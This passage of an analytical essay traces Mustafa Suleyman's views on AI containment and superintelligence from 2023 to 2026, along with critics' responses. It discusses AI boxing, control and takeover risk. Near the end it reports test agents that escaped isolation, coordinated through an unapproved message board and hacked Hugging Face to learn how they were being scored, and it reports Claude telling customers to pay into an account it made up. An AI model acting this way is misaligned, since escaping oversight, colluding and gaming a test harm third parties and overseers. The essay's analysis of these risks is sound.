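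Suleyman said it would not. He argued that the spread of power was the main threat. He also denied that a training run of that size was dangerous, because he did not believe a model would suddenly get "out of the box", deceive people and seek more resources. He thought the incentives to build such models were so strong that others would go ahead without him. Inflection had gained some influence over the rules by taking part, and it was one of seven companies that had recently signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. He promised to step back from autonomy and self-improvement when necessary.

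A reader commenting on *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the interview, called this "a pretty weak answer". The reader argued that because the race involved only a handful of companies, a chief executive who wanted to minimise the risk of extinction would at least try to negotiate a slowdown among them before giving up. The reader added that keeping a model's weights private does not stop its power from spreading if anyone can use it through an API. This point does not fit Inflection well, since Suleyman had told Wiblin that the company did not offer its model this way. In a reply, a commenter who appears to be Wiblin said that he had been short of time and sometimes had to trust the audience to judge an answer.

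The point about a negotiated slowdown is a good one. Someone can consistently want a rule that binds everybody while refusing to stop alone, and the proposal for choke points is roughly such a rule. But when Wiblin asked which commitments should become law, Suleyman suggested requiring companies to disclose the size of their models, preventing models from coaching people in making weapons, and banning their use for electioneering. None of these rules would have slowed Inflection's training, and none dealt directly with the two capabilities he had said should give people pause.

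Suleyman did not change his mind during the interview, though his closing remark that he had been talking about tactics and his call for ten times as many people to work on misalignment could look like a retreat in front of an audience that cared about the subject. He had volunteered his "nontrivial percentage" near the start, and he advised people to stop talking about paper clips in answer to a question about persuading sceptics. He also told Making Sense that he cared very deeply about existential risk.

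The disagreement was about the risk itself as well as how to present it to officials. On the same podcast, he said that he diverged from the "Bostrom camp" and that the idea of an AI that improves itself and suddenly takes over had taken up far more time than it justified. He was also confident that a training run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would be safe. He agreed with the existential-risk camp that misalignment needed much more research, but disagreed about how soon it could become catastrophic and whether that would happen suddenly.

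### Replies from people who feared superintelligence

Stuart Russell, one of the scientists who warned in 2014 that people might not be able to control AI in the long term, endorsed Suleyman and Bhaskar's book. In the opening pages of the paperback, he calls it a practical and optimistic guide to what he considers the central problem of the age, "how to retain power over entities far more powerful than ourselves". Publishers use endorsements to sell books, so this is not a considered review. Still, Russell describes the central issue as control over powerful machines rather than misuse by terrorists, and he evidently thought the book would help with it.

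Sam Harris had worried about superintelligence for years and was surprised that Suleyman was worried too. He told Suleyman on Making Sense that DeepMind's founders had seemed to be putting "a fairly brave face" on a problem that was making other people increasingly shrill. Harris said that Suleyman shared many of his concerns but placed the emphasis differently. They agreed that the incentives to build AI were overwhelming, and Harris compared the situation to repairing a rocket while it is taking off.

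Harris then asked whether the chance for containment had already passed. He and others concerned with safety had expected a laboratory to recognise when it had built something fundamentally new. The system would still be cut off from the internet, and its makers would test it before deciding whether to release it. Instead, companies were developing their most powerful models in public, with millions of users and connections to other software.

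Suleyman answered that there was plenty of time and that the idea of an AI in a box had always been "complete nonsense". Once somebody has an idea, he said, many others have roughly the same one within weeks, months or years, so a secret system in a bunker will not stay unique. This is a sound objection to relying on the box permanently, but not to testing a system in isolation before release, and physical segregation is part of the first step in his book. Harris was asking about the chance to decide before release, which would still be useful even if a rival were only a year behind.

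The most detailed criticism came from *Book review*, a review on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. The reviewer could "only guess" what Suleyman meant by containment. Suleyman says that developers should avoid recursive self-improvement and autonomy, but the reviewer says he "devotes just one sentence to that" and might think such rules no more important than a ban on AI in electioneering. The reviewer also found little about which rules would be easier to enforce. This is a serious gap, because some rules are probably much easier to enforce than others. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but would find it much harder to tell whether a company's software is helping to design its own successor.

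The reviewer complained that the book was vague about failure and also found it calmer in tone than Suleyman's most alarming sentences would suggest. Suleyman may have expected readers not to believe a more alarming book, or he may have resigned himself to humanity taking a big gamble. The interview with Wiblin supports the first explanation, since Suleyman said there that he had chosen his framing to win people over.

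In Issues in Science and Technology, Mitcham and Fuchs doubted the proposed Apollo program for AI safety mainly because of the politics, while the LessWrong reviewer's objection was technical. A central project might suit interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because researchers broadly agree on what they want from it, but they do not agree on how to tell an AI what goals to follow. The reviewer thought that RLHF, the leading method, would be adequate only if alignment turned out to be fairly easy, and that one big project might discourage people from looking for something safer. NASA had a clear goal and could measure its progress, but alignment researchers do not agree on what they are aiming for, which is a reason to fund several rival programs rather than one.

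Some of the other steps also depend on the danger growing slowly. Suleyman wants AI companies to be as open about their failures as airlines are about crashes. Aviation became safer because investigators learned from each accident and applied the lesson to the next aircraft. The reviewer noted that this is somewhat optimistic about how gradually AI failures will become more serious. If people cannot recover from the first major failure, they will have no chance to apply its lessons. The book also recommends limits on copying a model's weights, and the reviewer asked how anyone could be sure that an AI would not copy its own weights.

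The reviewer concluded that the advice was "likely too ordinary to address the magnitude of our coming challenges", but gave the book four stars, mainly because a reputable authority had seriously tried to tell ordinary readers that big changes were imminent. The reviewer guessed that perhaps 2 percent of those readers would change their minds.

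## From setting superintelligence aside to building it, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 Suleyman said that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence. In November 2025 he announced that he would lead a team at Microsoft to build one, though of a restricted kind that he calls humanist. His views on what nobody should build had changed little, but he now thought superintelligence was close, and he wrote that nobody knew how to control it.

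### From Inflection to Microsoft

At the start of 2024, Suleyman was still writing mainly about the ideas in *The Coming Wave*. In *Containment for AI*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, he compared containing AI with the American diplomat George Kennan's plan for the Cold War, in which the West would use hard power and economic and cultural pressure to keep the Soviet Union behind its borders. Suleyman wanted a similarly ambitious effort based on laws and treaties, with a huge global movement and a different culture in technology companies. The comparison conveys the scale of the task, but the West was containing a rival, whereas the companies and governments that would have to contain AI are also building it and hoping to profit from it.

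In March 2024 Suleyman joined Microsoft to run its new consumer AI unit. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI set clear limits on what he could do there, as Goldman and Kahn report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025). Bhaskar also works for Microsoft AI, on strategy and communications, according to MIX Conference's *Michael Bhaskar*. He does not seem to have commented publicly on the change of position. Because his job now includes communications, his views are even harder to tell from Suleyman's.

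The American paperback of *The Coming Wave* came out on 1 April 2025, with a short new afterword and a new subtitle, *AI, Power, and Our Future*. Suleyman and Bhaskar kept the glossary, in which ACI is the "fast-approaching" stage before AGI, and the opening chapter's admission that nobody has a plan for containment. Seven months before he announced the superintelligence team, Suleyman was therefore still arguing in print that readers should look first at less powerful AI.

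### What humanist superintelligence permits and forbids

Microsoft announced the team on 6 November 2025, after renegotiating its deal with OpenAI. Suleyman says he rejects the idea of a race to AGI, but Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), took the announcement as a sign that Microsoft wanted to catch up in that race. The timing suggests the new contract mattered at least as much as any change in his thinking about safety.

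He explained the idea the same day in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He sets a lower bar for AGI than the book's glossary does, since an AI only has to match people at all tasks to qualify. Microsoft would aim its systems at particular problems, limit their autonomy and keep people in control. He contrasts this with an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" and a machine designed to beat all humans at all tasks. In a version for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he also rules out a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself".

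These capabilities, which now define what his team may build, are almost the same as the two, autonomy and recursive self-improvement, that Suleyman had told 80,000 Hours should give people pause. The LessWrong reviewer had complained that the book covered those two in only one sentence.

Under this idea, Suleyman expects medical superintelligence within a few years, systems that help invent better batteries and perhaps make fusion power work, and a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one. He argues that specialised systems pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". This is plausible, because AlphaGo played Go better than any person and nobody had to worry about what else it might do.

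Suleyman's own examples are much less narrow than AlphaGo. The main one, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, solved 85 percent of a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Human doctors, who had to work without colleagues or textbooks, managed about 20 percent at best. MAI-DxO got its best results by coordinating copies of o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model that could also write software and discuss politics. Microsoft gave o3 a specialised task but did not make the model itself less general. The companion is even harder to call domain-specific, because he wants it to help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported.

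Much of the safety argument depends on keeping the systems narrow. Suleyman asks how anyone will contain, "let alone align", a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He puts containment before alignment, the more ambitious aim, which he describes as making the system care enough about people not to harm them. Because the system could keep improving, every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do both, constantly and forever. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer.

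Suleyman proposes humanist superintelligence to avoid the problem that people may be unable to contain something much more capable than themselves. Developers don't have to contain an open-ended system if they never build it, and he promises AI that serves people "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". But this works only if developers keep the limits on their systems despite competition, and Suleyman admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. A company that sells a cautious agent will be under pressure to give it a longer memory and more freedom to act as soon as a rival does, and he offers little beyond coordination between companies and governments to prevent this.

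The essay also reverses the emphasis of 2023. Most of its discussion of danger is about losing control of a system that improves itself. It mentions misuse only briefly, when Suleyman says that all this comes "before we even deal with the bad actors and the crazy garage tinkerers". His most vivid example two years earlier had been a person with a DNA synthesiser in the garage.

### Red lines, a code of conduct and calls for a slower pace

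Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". According to *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Suleyman told Bloomberg soon afterwards that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", and that containment and alignment were "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools. Windows Central quotes him calling this "a novel position in the industry".

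This promise is stronger than the one he gave 80,000 Hours, which was to step back from autonomy and self-improvement when necessary. But he did not say how anyone would determine that a system might run away, or whether someone outside Microsoft would make that judgment. A red line for release also would not stop a system from escaping during testing.

Microsoft published more detail on 14 September 2026, in a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Revell's (2026) *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* reports that the company wants the 37-page code to guide its models from 2027, and wants people to keep meaningful control over superintelligence. The draft starts from the premise that people matter more than AI. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) liked what he had read of it and took it as rejecting the idea that AI could one day be humanity's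 peer.

In a 2024 TED talk, Suleyman suggested thinking of AI as a new digital species. By September 2026 he was warning the BBC that badly managed AI could become a silicon species in competition with people, as Hunt reports in *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species* (2026). The same month he wrote that trying to develop conscious AI would be "catastrophic" for humanity, according to CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*.

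Suleyman said at a conference on 7 December 2026 that controlling AI would become "much, much more difficult" if models consulted their own feelings before acting, as Lichtenberg reports in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (2026). He thinks that only something with a biological pain network can suffer, and that no AI therefore deserves the protection owed to people and animals. People might well hesitate to switch off a machine they believed was suffering, so his worry about control is sensible. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine to feel anything, so a misaligned superintelligence is just as dangerous if Suleyman is right about consciousness. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in his being right, because it could not freely own and sell something with rights.

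By then the heads of rival companies were asking for limits too. Dario Amodei called on 30 November for a "speed limit" on AI development, mainly because he feared that recursive self-improvement was near, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Sam Altman wanted to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, and to relax the limit as safety measures and human abilities improved. Suleyman's proposal instead restricts what a system works on and how freely it acts.

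Suleyman said that Microsoft deliberately stays two or three months behind the frontier because being at the very front costs a great deal, which could equally mean money or risk. The delay would let Microsoft learn from an accident at another company, provided the accident happened early and the other company was open about it. It does little to slow other companies, because having a large rival three months behind gives them a good reason to hurry. Lichtenberg reports that in the same conversation Suleyman described training runs with 1,000 times today's computation as already "baked into the system" and said of safety, alignment and containment, "I think it's the only thing that matters."

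His old worry that talk of superintelligence would put officials off has also dated. In September 2026 RAND, an American research organisation that has long advised the military, published a strategy for the United States on the way to superintelligence. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, it recommends keeping options open, for example by investing in safety research and building technology to verify possible international agreements. Google DeepMind, which grew out of the company Suleyman co-founded, now treats the subject similarly. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, sets out four routes from AGI to superintelligence, including recursive self-improvement, and describes the subject as moving from philosophical speculation to questions of research and governance.

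### Objections from both camps

In September 2025, two months before Suleyman's announcement, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that no company can yet build a superintelligence safely, whatever its intentions, and that governments should ban the attempt by treaty. They would presumably agree with much of what Suleyman writes about control, but they would say that if nobody has a reassuring answer, Microsoft should not have a superintelligence team. Suleyman would have to reply that his team is building something else. That reply is convincing for a machine that only diagnoses illness, but much less so for a general model that Microsoft uses for diagnosis.

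In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. This partly fits Suleyman, who warns of a technology that could escape human control and then offers his own team's version as the superintelligence that the world wants. But he also insists that people can choose which kind of AI to build, and he welcomes outside oversight. O'Sullivan's objection is also about who gains power from such a story, and he could be right about that even if the danger were real.

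### The 2023 forecasts at the end of 2026

Suleyman and Bhaskar expected AI to match people at a great variety of tasks within three years. AI exceeded that expectation in mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude, working with one of the company's mathematicians, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Suleyman now gives a later date for office work. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks done at a computer within twelve to eighteen months. Lichtenberg reports that Suleyman said in December that AI would exceed people at "many, if not most" digital tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028.

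So the book was roughly right about the direction of AI, though its prediction about ordinary work was perhaps a year or two early. This is evidence against the sceptics' view that the technology would stall well short of human ability. LeCun's 2023 argument, however, was about systems trained only on language, and developers now also train them in other ways. The case for setting superintelligence aside is weaker too, because it depended on a long gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

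The forecast for the Modern Turing Test, Suleyman's online retail challenge, did worse, and the sceptics were closer, at least on timing. He expected an AI to pass with minor human help within about a year. *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes what happened when Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025, after that year was up. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and lost money. Its task was far easier than Suleyman's, though models have improved a lot since. His date for full autonomy, three to five years after the book, falls between 2026 and 2028, so that forecast may still come true. But he said in December that models "are going to be incredible planners", so he evidently thinks that planning, one of the ingredients he called missing in 2023,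 still needs to improve.

Suleyman was too relaxed about open models. In 2023 he expected them to stay two or three years behind the frontier, but by the end of 2026 the best were only some months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) identifies the leading open model as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the Chinese company Moonshot had released its weights a month earlier. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent. The progress of open models supports the book's argument about proliferation more strongly than Suleyman's forecast did. It should also worry people concerned about existential risk,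 because a dangerous capability developed at one careful company may become available to everyone before anyone has learned to control it.

Suleyman had agreed with Wiblin that a system resisting human control was a problem at least ten years away. In July 2026, less than three years later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

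This is the clearest evidence for the existential-risk camp. Suleyman had said he did not believe that a model would suddenly get out of the box and seek more resources. These agents did get out, and for the kind of reason Bostrom described, because breaking in helped them pursue a goal that was harmless in itself. The software agent in the racing game had also chased a score, but it never left the game. Still, OpenAI was testing these agents' hacking abilities, which made a break-in more likely than in ordinary use. Trying to find out the marking scheme is also very different from trying to disempower humanity.

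Whether the danger will grow quickly depends largely on AI self-improvement, and the evidence about that conflicts. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Its members give a 35 to 65 percent chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

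A month earlier, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, as Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. AI can speed up coding much more than it speeds up research, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes a fifth of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of the original time, a speed-up of only about 22 percent. The gain would be dramatic only once AI could also choose experiments and interpret results.

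Google DeepMind's steady progress supports the sceptics, though less than it did in October. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Forecasts can easily be wrong by years, and a company has its own reasons for describing progress as fast or slow. But Suleyman had named self-improvement as one of the two things that could bring the danger closer, and by that test his estimate of a decade looks much too long.

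Misuse, which he expected first, has happened. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered that month, found that the hackers had spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that only the hijacking of the tool was new, and that the other steps needed no AI.

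The case supports the book's claim that misuse would do serious damage before superintelligence arrived. It is poor evidence for the claim that AI lets small groups do what only states could do before, because the FBI attributes the theft to a state whose hackers were already among the most experienced in the world. Sceptics can fairly say that AI gave the thieves one more weak point to exploit in a crime that people planned and carried out. The theft was also far less serious than the engineered pandemic the book warns of.
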